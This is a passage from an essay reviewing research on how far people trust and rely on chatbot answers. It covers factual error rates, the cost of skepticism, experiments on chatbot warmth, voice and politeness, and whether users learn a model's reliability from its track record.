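These rates measure different things. A low rate per claim can still mean frequent errors per conversation. In the conversations about 60 issues, only 4.3% of claims scored 50 or less, but a quarter of the conversations contained at least one such claim. More than half of those claims were borderline, scoring exactly 50. For answers about voting, the error rate depends heavily on how strict the standard is. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found fault with 29% of answers to generic questions in English, but more than half of those were only incomplete or unclear, and 12% were inaccurate or outdated.

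The best measure of everyday use would be a sample of what people really ask. OpenAI sampled such questions for its 2025 models, with web browsing switched on, and found a major false claim in 4.8% of responses from the reasoning version of GPT-5 and 22.0% from the earlier model o3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model made substantially fewer factual errors than the previous one on conversations that users had flagged for mistakes, but OpenAI warns that these are unusually hard cases, so they don't give an everyday error rate.

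Chatbots now seem fairly good at resisting outright falsehoods. They did well on 30 questions built around Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and none of the chatbots repeated the main misinformation on sensitive civic topics. The errors it found were often outdated answers, or rules for one part of the UK presented as applying everywhere. Such answers are hard to catch because they are nearly right. Looking at the sources won't always help, because according to Oumi, the company that tested Google's summaries, about half contained facts their sources didn't support.

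### What skepticism can cost

With error rates this low on many subjects, distrusting a model can do more harm than good. Suppose a user rejects 10% of a model's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and replaces each rejected answer with their own, which is right half the time. The table shows the results for 100 questions.

| | Model right 60% of the time | Model right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
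| Right answers the user keeps | 54 | 85.5 |
| Right answers the user rejects | 6 | 9.5 |
| Wrong answers the user rejects | 20 | 2.5 |
| Replacements that are right | 13 | 6 |
| Final accuracy | 67% | 91.5% |

The same habits raise accuracy by seven percentage points with the weaker model and lower it by 3.5 with the better one. Of the answers the user rejects, 20 out of 26 are wrong with the weaker model but only 2.5 out of 12 with the better one, because the better model gives many more right answers that the user can reject by mistake.

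If *a* is the model's accuracy, *u* the share of right answers the user rejects, *r* the share of wrong answers they reject and *s* their accuracy alone, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *r* × *s* − *a* × *u* × (1 − *s*)

The first term counts the errors the user corrects, and the second counts the right answers the user spoils. With the numbers above, the two are equal when the model is right about 83% of the time. This user should therefore doubt a chatbot on finance but accept what it writes about general facts. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude gave wrong or outdated information on one voting question in three and ChatGPT on one in ten, though their developers dispute parts of the findings. On those figures, the user would gain by doubting Claude on voting but lose by doubting ChatGPT.

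This user at least rejects wrong answers more readily than right ones. If someone rejected 30% of all answers at random, their accuracy would fall from 60% to 57% with the weaker model and from 95% to 81.5% with the better one.

But the loss comes from replacing the model's answers with guesses. If the user instead looked up every doubtful answer in a perfectly reliable source, accuracy with the better model would rise to 97.5%. This would take time, since the user would make 12 searches to correct 2.5 errors, or nearly five per error, compared with 1.3 for the weaker model. A two-minute check on an answer with a 5% chance of being wrong is worthwhile only if the mistake would be worse than losing 40 minutes. By that standard, most people can reasonably follow a recipe without checking it, but not a medicine dose.

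### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Research on forecasting suggests that people sometimes trust machines too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, for example about how well business students would do. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake. This reluctance to use a better-performing algorithm, called *algorithm aversion*, leads to underreliance.

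In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by Logg, Minson and Moore, people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from people, but they probably still relied on the algorithm too little. They estimated quantities such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice, and could then revise their estimates. Despite their preference for the algorithm, known as *algorithm appreciation*, on average they moved less than halfway toward its estimate. If two estimates are equally good and their errors are independent, the best policy is to average them. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

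The two findings are compatible, because aversion appeared after people saw the algorithm fail, while those who showed appreciation had mostly seen no errors. It isn't clear how far either finding applies to chatbots. A forecast can be scored once the outcome is known, but chatbot users often don't find out that an answer was wrong, so they may never see the failures that put people off algorithms. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected only 7.3% of the right answers they looked at, which doesn't suggest much aversion. The forecasting research shows that people can undertrust a good algorithm, but not that chatbot users generally do.

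### What users do in real conversations

Records of real conversations avoid the problem of planted errors. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The conversations came from ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared chats, and WildChat, whose users had agreed to have their chats collected. ShareChat runs from April 2023 to October 2025, so the models are no longer current.

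A language model sorted the users' messages. In 368,644 exchanges, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. The researchers counted a reply as *checking* if it asked for evidence or confirmation, *challenging* if it disputed the answer, and *accepting* if the user simply carried on. For example, if a chatbot writes that applications close on Friday according to an agency's official notice, "Where does it say that?" is checking, and "The notice says Monday" is challenging. Users visibly checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the replies.

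That is much more than one would expect of gullible people. Their questions were also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most skeptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned about 71% or more of the answers. These skeptical conversations made up 14.0% of those that began with a request for technical help but only 5.2% of those about writing. This makes sense if people question answers when something visibly goes wrong, such as when code won't run.

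Users often had little to check the answers against. The chatbots appealed to research, experts, reports or other authorities in 31.9% of the responses but gave a web address in only 1.33%, a ratio of about 24 to 1. A manual check suggested that a third of the detected appeals were false positives, which would reduce the ratio to about 16 to 1. The collections also didn't preserve every source shown to users, so the true share of answers with a link was probably higher. Even so, references to "research" were almost uncorrelated with the presence of a link.

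The wording of an answer was only weakly related to how users responded. Users checked and challenged answers slightly more often when the answers expressed uncertainty. They also challenged confidently worded answers slightly more often, though confident wording had no clear association with checking. This doesn't fit the idea that confidence simply makes readers less critical. However, the study was observational, and chatbots may have sounded more confident on topics where users knew enough to disagree.

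Users who challenge an answer don't necessarily find out whether it is right. Someone who asks "Are you sure?" is consulting the same system that gave the answer, and someone who offers a correction may be wrong. Biswas and Lin didn't measure whether the answers were accurate, so their data can't show whether users challenged the inaccurate ones. Suppose 95% of the answers were accurate. Even if users had challenged every inaccurate one, about 83% of their challenges would have been to accurate answers. Acceptance is just as hard to interpret, because a user who carries on may have checked the answer elsewhere, and a user who closes the chat without replying isn't in the data. The 28.7% challenge rate therefore shows that users are not passive, but it can't be converted into a rate of overreliance or underreliance.

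### Poor discrimination under the right amount of trust

The case that people trust chatbots about as much as they should is strong wherever error rates are low. It is much weaker on which answers they trust, because a perfectly calibrated reader can still accept every error. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and this can't be explained as unavoidable, because the models' internal probabilities distinguished them much better.

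Better models make this harder to fix. For a user who is right half the time alone, replacing the answers they doubt from a 60% accurate model with their own improves accuracy if they are more than 1.5 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. With a 95% accurate model, they must be more than 19 times as likely, and the user in the worked example is only five times as likely. Unless they can look answers up, people with an ordinary ability to tell right answers from wrong ones will be right most often if they accept all of such a model's answers. They will then also accept occasional errors, such as when Claude gave voter registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones.

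## Whether humanlike manner or perceived competence raises trust

If people trust a chatbot because it seems like a person, anything that makes it seem more human should lead them to accept more of its answers, including signs of feeling that have nothing to do with knowing facts. If they trust it because it seems good at answering questions, only signs of competence should matter, and expressing delight should not make it more convincing.

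These predictions can differ because people attribute agency and experience to chatbots separately. For example, someone can think ChatGPT has an excellent memory but no feelings.

### Advice about the populations of countries

The survey of 410 Americans by Colombatto and colleagues also included a preregistered test of reliance. In each of 40 rounds, participants chose which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. They then saw an answer attributed to ChatGPT and could change their own. The attributed answers actually came from people who had done the task earlier, which let the researchers control the accuracy and format of the advice.

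The advice conflicted with participants' answers in 39% of rounds, and they switched to it in 58% of those. Participants who rated ChatGPT higher on intelligence switched more often, while those who rated it higher on experience switched slightly less often. Ratings of consciousness had a weak negative correlation with switching (−0.10). The data were about 50 times as probable under the hypothesis that consciousness ratings had no link with switching as under the hypothesis that the two rose together (a Bayes factor of about 50).

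Participants who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT reported more trust in its advice in general (a correlation of 0.25), although they hadn't followed it more. A study that only asked about trust would have suggested that attributing consciousness to ChatGPT makes people rely on it. Frequent users of companion apps such as Replika also attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT, but they took its advice less often.

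These are correlations, so they can't show that people take ChatGPT's advice because they think it is intelligent. People who like technology may both rate it highly and follow it. The intelligence ratings also come close to measuring whether people think ChatGPT is reliable, since someone who thinks it knows and remembers things will probably think it knows the populations of countries. Ratings of experience were low on average, so a minority of participants could account for most of the slight negative trend. Believing that ChatGPT has feelings has no obvious bearing on whether to trust its population figures, but it could matter more when someone asks about a quarrel with a friend.

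The task measured how willing people were to take advice, but it gave them little chance to show good judgment about when to take it. Participants were right 62.7% of the time before seeing the advice, and the advice was right 62.5% of the time. When the two conflicted, each was therefore right about half the time. Participants' final accuracy was 63.1%, so they must have accepted wrong advice nearly as often as right advice.

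The advice was also only the name of a country, with no friendly tone, voice or first-person pronoun. The study therefore tested the beliefs people brought to the task, not Nass and Moon's version of the person view, in which social cues trigger habits regardless of what people believe.

To find out whether beliefs about a model's mind affect trust, researchers have to change those beliefs. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch one of three short videos about language models or no video. One video explained how a model generates text, another presented models as tools for certain tasks, and the third described them as potential companions with intentions. The researchers kept the videos as similar as they could in other respects.

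Participants who watched the companion video attributed more mental capacities to language models than other participants did. The machine and tool videos didn't change those attributions but did affect how much participants trusted models' answers, so trust can change even when people's beliefs about models' minds don't. In a second study with 604 people, the machine video made participants less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers. This skepticism is useful because an answer that contradicts itself must be partly wrong. But the video may have worked by teaching people how models produce text rather than by making models seem less like people.

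### A synthetic voice and the word "I"

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) varied two humanlike features while keeping the content of the answers the same. They had 2,165 Americans ask what looked like a language model 20 prepared questions about health, careers, medications, travel and cooking. Answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Some participants only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud.

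Participants who heard the voice found the system more humanlike, though by less than one point on a scale that went up to 25. They also rated its answers as more accurate. But they didn't rate the system as more trustworthy overall, and they were just as likely to say they would check its answers elsewhere. The word "I" made no difference to how humanlike the system seemed. It made answers about medications seem more accurate and less risky, but had the opposite effect on answers about careers.

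A follow-up study, *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), compared four generations in a sample of 1,530 Americans. Speech again made the system seem more humanlike and its answers seem more accurate, with no sign that the effect differed between generations. The word "I" again had no consistent effect. Adults aged 18 to 26 found the system less humanlike and trusted it less than older people did. The generations also differed in which answers they would check, with baby boomers more likely to check those about medications and health disorders and the youngest adults more likely to check those about cooking.

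The effect of the voice fits the person view, but repetition could also explain it. Participants who heard the voice received each answer twice, in writing and aloud, and repetition tends to make statements more believable. A comparison group that read each answer twice would help separate the two explanations.

The 2024 experiment also found that participants who considered the system more humanlike rated it as much more trustworthy. This correlation can be misleading, because adding a voice made the system seem more humanlike without making it seem more trustworthy. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that the questionnaire counted competence among its five humanlike qualities, so part of the correlation may only show that people trust a system they consider competent. Another is that the voice changed the humanlike score so little that the experiment may have missed any resulting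 change in trust.

### A warm chatbot that was wrong half the time

*The Decision to Verify* directly measured whether people accept wrong answers, which ratings of accuracy don't show. In the experiment, 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, whose first answer was wrong on three of them. For example, when asked which animals other than primates first showed that they could recognize themselves in a mirror, the chatbot named either bottlenose dolphins (right) or Asian elephants (wrong).

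Roughly half of the participants used a neutral chatbot, and the rest used a warm one. The warm chatbot's opening answers were the neutral ones rewritten to start with "Amazing question!", include some emojis and emotional words, and make a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Participants could question the chatbot or search the web before answering, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

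Participants accepted wrong answers more often from the warm chatbot than from the neutral one. Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreement, so someone who accepted 40% of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept about 58% of the warm one's. However, the data are compatible with anything from a slight increase in the odds to a nearly fourfold one.

The researchers emphasize that the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance. The results therefore don't show that warmth has a special effect on errors. The simplest interpretation is that warmth makes people more willing to accept any answer, which increases overreliance and reduces underreliance. This is uncertain because the effect was smaller and not significant when the researchers analyzed all the answers together. If the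 effect is real, warmth could do extra harm when developers train it into the model, since the Oxford researchers found that such training increases errors.

The chatbot's perceived ability predicted agreement much more strongly than its warmth did. After each question, participants rated how difficult they thought it was for the chatbot. When this rating was one standard deviation higher, the odds of agreement were about five times lower for right answers and more than six times lower for wrong ones. Doubting the chatbot's ability therefore helped people reject errors but also led them to reject good answers. However, participants gave these ratings after answering, so some may have rejected the chatbot's answer first and then decided that the question was hard for it.

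### Who checked the chatbot's answers

Warmth had no detectable effect on whether participants looked for other sources, which depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 didn't open any. Participants were no more likely to consult these websites when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other sources and more likely to send follow-up questions to the same chatbot, in effect asking it to confirm its own answer. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to open ordinary websites.

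Opening ordinary websites was not associated with better accuracy, perhaps partly because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict. For example, many web pages name Asian elephants as the first animals to pass the mirror test, so someone who searched could easily find support for the chatbot's mistake. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but the same people were no more accurate on questions where they consulted those tools more than usual. Better searchers may therefore be more likely to consult other AI tools, without the tools being the reason for their accuracy.

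Participants who knew terms such as "token" and "hallucination" did better when the chatbot was wrong, although they checked no more often than others. They may have been better at judging what they found. Most people who started the survey left after learning they had to install the browser extension, so those who stayed may check more or less than users in general.

### Warmth and competence varied separately

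*The Decision to Verify* varied warmth but only measured perceived ability. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) varied both. The 115 participants, mostly students, each had 18 short exchanges with a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0. For about half of them, hidden instructions set the chatbot's warmth and competence to minimal, medium or maximal, in all nine combinations. For the others, the instructions varied cognitive empathy (understanding someone's perspective) and affective empathy (sharing their feelings) in the same way.

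After every two exchanges, participants rated the chatbot on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how much the ratings rose when each quality went from minimal to maximal.

| Quality raised | How humanlike | How competent | How trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.40 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No clear effect | +2.97 | +2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.80 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

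Affective empathy is the best test of the person view here, because it is a sign of feeling and little else. It made the chatbot seem more humanlike but did not raise trust. Competence raised trust without making the chatbot seem more humanlike. Everything that raised trust also raised perceived competence. Warmth raised trust somewhat, but it also made the chatbot seem a little more competent, which may explain part of the increase in trust.

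Participants who asked about relationships or a healthy lifestyle found the chatbot more humanlike than participants who asked about biology or American history did, but they didn't trust it more.

The instructions changed the content of the chatbot's answers as well as their tone, which limits what these results can show about misplaced trust. A chatbot told to be minimally competent will probably give worse answers, and people are right to trust it less. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a chatbot looks competent but is wrong, which is the situation that leads to overreliance. Each participant also encountered all nine versions of the chatbot, which probably made the differences more obvious than they would be to someone who uses only one. The trust ratings may not predict behavior either, since people who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT said they trusted it more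 but didn't take more of its advice.

### A polite chatbot that misled people less

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2024), in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, found that a polite chatbot misled fewer people than a neutral one, the opposite of what we would expect if a friendly manner made people readier to agree. In the study, 196 students at a public university and a military academy took a quiz of 30 difficult multiple-choice questions. Of the students, 76 worked alone, 68 had a simulated chatbot with a neutral tone, and 52 had one with a polite tone. The chatbot was right on 21 questions and wrong on nine. One wrong answer credited Hearst Castle, which the architect Julia Morgan designed, to an invented Italian immigrant called Giancarlo Fabbroni.

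Pak and colleagues report how often students accepted the chatbot's right and wrong answers. These figures fit the quiz scores only if they are shares of all 30 questions. The approximate rates below therefore use the 21 right answers and the nine wrong ones as denominators. For the AUC, accepting an answer counts as high credence and rejecting it as low.

| | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot |
|---|---|---|
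| Overreliance | 83% | 67% |
| Underreliance | 9% | 11% |
| AUC | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Students with the polite chatbot were more cautious and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Pak and colleagues reach the same conclusion, though they appear to have calculated their scores from the undivided shares, which makes students look more cautious than they were. Even with the polite chatbot, students accepted about two-thirds of its wrong answers. Their quiz scores were barely higher, at 69% correct compared with 68% for students with the neutral chatbot. Students who worked alone got 39%.

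Politeness didn't change how much students said they trusted the chatbot or how expert they thought it was, but those who had the polite chatbot found the quiz more mentally demanding. Pak and colleagues suggest that polite wording drew more attention to the answers, so students examined them more closely. They also consider whether students reacted only because the politeness was unexpected, in which case the effect might fade as users got used to it.

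The result is easier to reconcile with the others if we treat politeness as different from warmth. The warm chatbot in *The Decision to Verify* was enthusiastic, while the polite one used phrases such as "With respect", a formal expression that people often use before disagreeing. The polite rewrites could also be awkward. One described Fabbroni's "solitary night and weekend efforts evading public eye" and ended by suggesting that his role deserved further inquiry. A reader might doubt this version because it is harder to read, as research on processing fluency would predict, or because the suggestion of further inquiry makes the matter seem unsettled. The polite answers were also about eight to ten words longer on average, so manner wasn't the only thing that changed.

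Feedback may also matter. Students in the quiz learned after every question whether they had been right, so those who trusted the chatbot too much soon saw their mistakes. Participants who used the warm chatbot got no such feedback. A polite tone that makes people pay attention could help more when they also learn how often the chatbot is wrong. This explanation is a guess, because no experiment has yet compared warm and polite wording under the same conditions.

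### The version of the person view that survives

Little evidence suggests that people rely on chatbots because they believe the chatbots have feelings. People who attributed more experience to ChatGPT took its advice slightly less often, and people trusted a chatbot that seemed to share their feelings no more than one that didn't. A voice or a warm tone could affect trust even if people don't believe the chatbot has a mind. Such effects would fit Nass and Moon's claim that social cues trigger habits, but both effects are uncertain and have other possible explanations. Only seven participants in *The Decision to Verify* mentioned warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, and four of them counted it against the chatbot. If warmth influenced the rest, they either didn't notice or didn't think it worth mentioning.

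The link Colombatto and colleagues found between intelligence ratings and advice-taking still supports the person view, but it supports the machine heuristic just as much. Someone who credits ChatGPT with memory and reasoning may be thinking of it as a knowledgeable person, as Kubsch suggests readers do when they imagine an author, or as an accurate machine, and the ratings can't distinguish these possibilities.

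Feelings might still matter for personal advice. Participants who discussed relationships with Kadambi and colleagues' chatbots didn't report more trust, but those exchanges were brief, and the researchers didn't measure whether participants followed the advice. Someone who has confided in the same companion chatbot for months may respond differently.

### An experiment that could decide

A better test would vary signs of feeling and signs of competence independently while keeping the factual content of the answers the same. Researchers could write one right and one wrong answer to each of a set of questions. They would add either a sentence that expresses feeling, such as pleasure at helping, or a neutral sentence of the same length. A note above the chat would give the model's supposed score on similar questions as either 95% or 70%, making four versions of every answer. The researchers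 would need to tell participants afterward that the scores were invented.

Participants would give their own answer, then decide whether to accept the chatbot's. The researchers would record acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. Some participants would also rate the chatbot's capacity for feeling and its intelligence, to check that the added sentence and the note had worked. The others would skip these ratings, since asking whether a chatbot has feelings could itself suggest that it does.

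The experiment would need about 1,600 independent judgments of wrong answers in each group to reliably detect a rise in overreliance from 50% to 55%. *The Decision to Verify* had 597 judgments of wrong answers across both of its groups, and they weren't independent, because each participant made about three.

If only the note about the model's score affected acceptance, trust would depend on perceived competence. If the sentence about feeling also raised acceptance, along with ratings of perceived feeling, the result would renew support for the stronger version of the person view. If it raised acceptance but not those ratings, the result would suggest a social habit that doesn't depend on believing the chatbot feels anything.

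## Whether users learn from experience how reliable a model is

People who take advice from the same person for long enough usually find out how good it is. If most reliance on chatbots is reasonable, a chatbot's record should gradually correct users' first impressions in the same way. If people judge speakers by stubborn habits, the record should make little difference. Macrine expects social habits, at least, to persist whatever users know about the system.

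To learn from a model's past answers how reliable it is, users have to find out which answers were right and then work out what that implies about a new question, and they can go wrong at either step.

### Generalizing from one answer to another

A teacher who sees a pupil solve a hard equation assumes the pupil can also add fractions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such inferences about language models. Their *human generalization function*, *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*), is the credence a person has, after seeing model *f*'s answer to question *x′*, that the model will answer question *x* correctly.

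To measure how people generalize from one answer to another, researchers asked them how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 sets of test tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate at all, so the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs that would change people's minds. It predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, a right answer to a basic question about color had little effect on what people expected in chemistry, but a wrong answer was more likely to lower their expectations, as would be sensible when judging a colleague.

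People can misjudge a model's reliability when its abilities don't follow the human pattern. In one case from the survey, people who saw a model correctly calculate an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but the model then got the arithmetic wrong.

Vafa and colleagues use an imaginary case to show how this can make a better model less useful. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn before multivariable. Suppose a user has ten questions of each kind. After trying model A, the user gives it only the arithmetic and gets ten right answers. After seeing model B handle multivariable calculus, the user gives it all 30 questions and gets 20 right answers and ten wrong ones. Model B's user is worse off if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does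 good.

The researchers then compared eight real models with people's estimated expectations. When right and wrong answers counted equally, expectations fitted GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. When errors counted so heavily that a person would use a model only if 99% sure it would answer correctly, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca scored 0.392.

That reversal is smaller than it sounds. The scoring adjusts for how many errors each model makes, so at the strictest setting it mostly reflects how much people doubted that the model would correctly answer the questions it got wrong. For all eight models, people put the chance of a correct answer to those questions at a little over 60%. GPT-4's users would have trusted it slightly more on each question it got wrong, but they would have met fewer errors. The result suggests that greater ability did not make a model's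 remaining errors easier to predict, but it doesn't show that people came to more harm with GPT-4. All eight models are also obsolete.

### Why success means less when a model succeeds

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why exams work for people. People misunderstand a concept in only a few of the many possible ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write haikus with the same mistake. A person's correct definition is therefore good evidence that they can recognize and write haikus. If a model can fail in ways that no person would, its correct definition is weaker evidence that it can do the same.

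"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could define and use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time, but when they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked for an example of it. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. These models are old, and newer ones probably fail less often. The paper also assumes that a person who can define a concept can use it, but plenty of people could define a Shakespearean sonnet without being able to write one in correct meter.

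Newer evidence suggests that how hard a question is for people is a rough guide to how hard it is for models. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested models and five French speakers on trivia questions labeled beginner, confirmed or expert. On the topics where the models were weakest, people's accuracy fell gradually as the questions got harder, while the models scored close to chance even on beginner questions. In *The Shared Word* (2026), models generally did better on the Dutch word puzzles that people found easier. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments had got wrong, and the researchers found no single reason for this.

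People tend to expect models to struggle with the same problems humans do, which Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) call projection in *Human Learning about AI*. On the podcast Colloquy, Raux explains that people expected both humans and an AI to do worse on problems that humans find harder. Their predictions were fairly accurate for humans, but the AI didn't do worse on those problems, so people overestimated it on the easier ones and underestimated it on the harder ones.

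Projection can cause underreliance as well as overreliance. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had potential users judge a chatbot that gave parenting advice. Of two equally uninformative answers, the one less like what a person would say reduced trust in the chatbot more and left people less interested in using it again. According to Raux, about 95% of this chatbot's answers were helpful, so people who gave up on it because of one odd reply lost a source that was usually helpful.

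### Trust that spreads from one task to another

A chatbot user might check grammar, plan a trip and ask about a photograph in one conversation. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people did these three tasks with a simulated AI whose accuracy differed between tasks. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the accuracy people expected of the AI at the end of one task was associated with a 3 to 4 point increase in the accuracy they expected at the start of the next.

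A model that is good at one task is often good at others, so it is reasonable for users to let its performance on one task modestly affect what they expect on the next. The researchers were therefore too strict in expecting rational users to start afresh with each task. Users make a mistake when they keep assuming that abilities are related after seeing that they are not. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people did this with earlier AI systems, expecting a system's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

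Within each task, people changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as much as Bayes' rule required. Suppose a user expects a model to be right 80% of the time and holds this belief as firmly as if they had seen it get eight out of ten answers right. After four wrong answers in a row, the user should expect it to be right 8 times in 14, or 57% of the time. Someone who changed their belief half as much would expect 69%.

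Even a perfect learner would need a long time to find out where a model fails. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, pictures possible tasks as points along a line. The model knows the right answers at some points and has to fill the gaps between them. For a task at *x*, between known points at *a* and *b*, its expected squared error is

(*x* − *a*) × (*b* − *x*) ÷ (*b* − *a*)

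The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. It is 0.5 in the middle of a 2-unit gap and 2 in the middle of an 8-unit gap. If half the gaps are 2 units long and half are 8, the average gap is 5. But a task placed at random falls in a long gap 80% of the time, so the average gap a user encounters is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8. A model can therefore seem worse in use than its average coverage suggests. Doubling the number of known points halves every gap, but 80% of tasks still fall in the longer ones.

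Gans's model assumes that people's tasks are spread evenly along the line. But people often ask about popular subjects, which training text covers well, so they may encounter fewer long gaps than the model predicts. Gans's point about learning doesn't depend on that assumption. A user who knows only a language model's average accuracy can't tell which tasks to give it, and real tasks differ in so many ways that a few dozen answers reveal little about most of them.

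### Using a model without finding out whether it was right

Using a chatbot doesn't necessarily teach people how accurate it is. *Authorship Drift* (2026) followed 302 people as they wrote with a language model's help and found that their trust was mostly stable during the session. When trust changed, it rose more often than it fell, mainly among people who had started with little trust. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) surveyed 115 people, mostly young adults, and found that frequent users trusted ChatGPT more. Frequent users may have learned that it works well for them, or people who trusted it from the start may use it more.

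To find out whether people learn from a chatbot's record, researchers have to control both the record and what people are told about it. Jones and colleagues did this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions with two possible answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe drops a rock into the pool (it falls). Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, and could change their own answers afterward.

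In the first four conversations, the adviser established a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the table shows how many participants adopted its answer.

| Experiment and adviser | Told the right answers? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
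| 1: conversation with GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: conversation with GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: conversation with an AI | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: conversation with an AI | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: bare hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: bare hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: conversation with GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: conversation with a person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

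### Experiments 1 and 2

In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the right answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, about a question they had been unsure of, they followed a consistently right adviser more often than a consistently wrong one. But 61% still followed an adviser that had been wrong all four previous times, even though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 on average.

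This could be a failure to learn, but cautious learners might behave much the same. On the fifth question, participants' stated confidence in their own answers was equivalent to about a 60% chance of being right. The slow learner in the earlier example would still expect the adviser to be right 69% of the time after four errors, and so would follow it. A more suspicious participant could have decided that the adviser was wrong on purpose and picked the other answer, but participants considered deliberate deception about as likely as honest error, so most had no clear reason to do that.

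Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who never learned the right answers. About nine in ten followed the adviser in the fifth conversation, whatever its record. Their trust was high from the start and stayed high, which led Jones and colleagues to conclude that people begin by trusting chatbots and lose that trust only when they learn of errors.

### Experiment 3: confident answers and bare hints

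Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. The last question was now the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, 67% of students gave in to an adviser that had been right before, and 21% gave in to one that had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the adviser's record had no detectable effect.

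Half the students saw only a hint that named an answer, with no conversation. Far fewer of them changed their minds than students who had a conversation, but with feedback they too were more likely to follow a source that had previously been right (25%) than one that had been wrong (6%). On the main measure, the source's record did not have a significantly smaller effect for hints than for conversations. People can therefore learn how reliable a source is without first building trust through conversation.

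Because the last piece of advice was always wrong, the results with feedback are not the good calibration they appear to be. Two-thirds of the students who had learned to trust the helpful adviser gave up a correct answer they had been sure of, compared with only 38% of students without feedback. Feedback taught students how often the adviser had been right, but not how to recognize its next error, and a good record made that error more persuasive. Users of a very accurate chatbot face the same problem.

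### Experiment 4: people as advisers

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with other participants who served as advisers. All 263 people who received advice also received feedback. Across all five conversations, including those in which they and the adviser already agreed, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time. A perfect record also helped GPT-5 much more than it helped human advisers.

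GPT-5 explained answers better than the human advisers did, so this result doesn't show that people prefer advice because it comes from a machine. The advisers had to defend assigned answers, and about half the time they had chosen the other answer themselves. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Even when they argued for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations (one claimed that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity"), compared with 4.8% for GPT-5.

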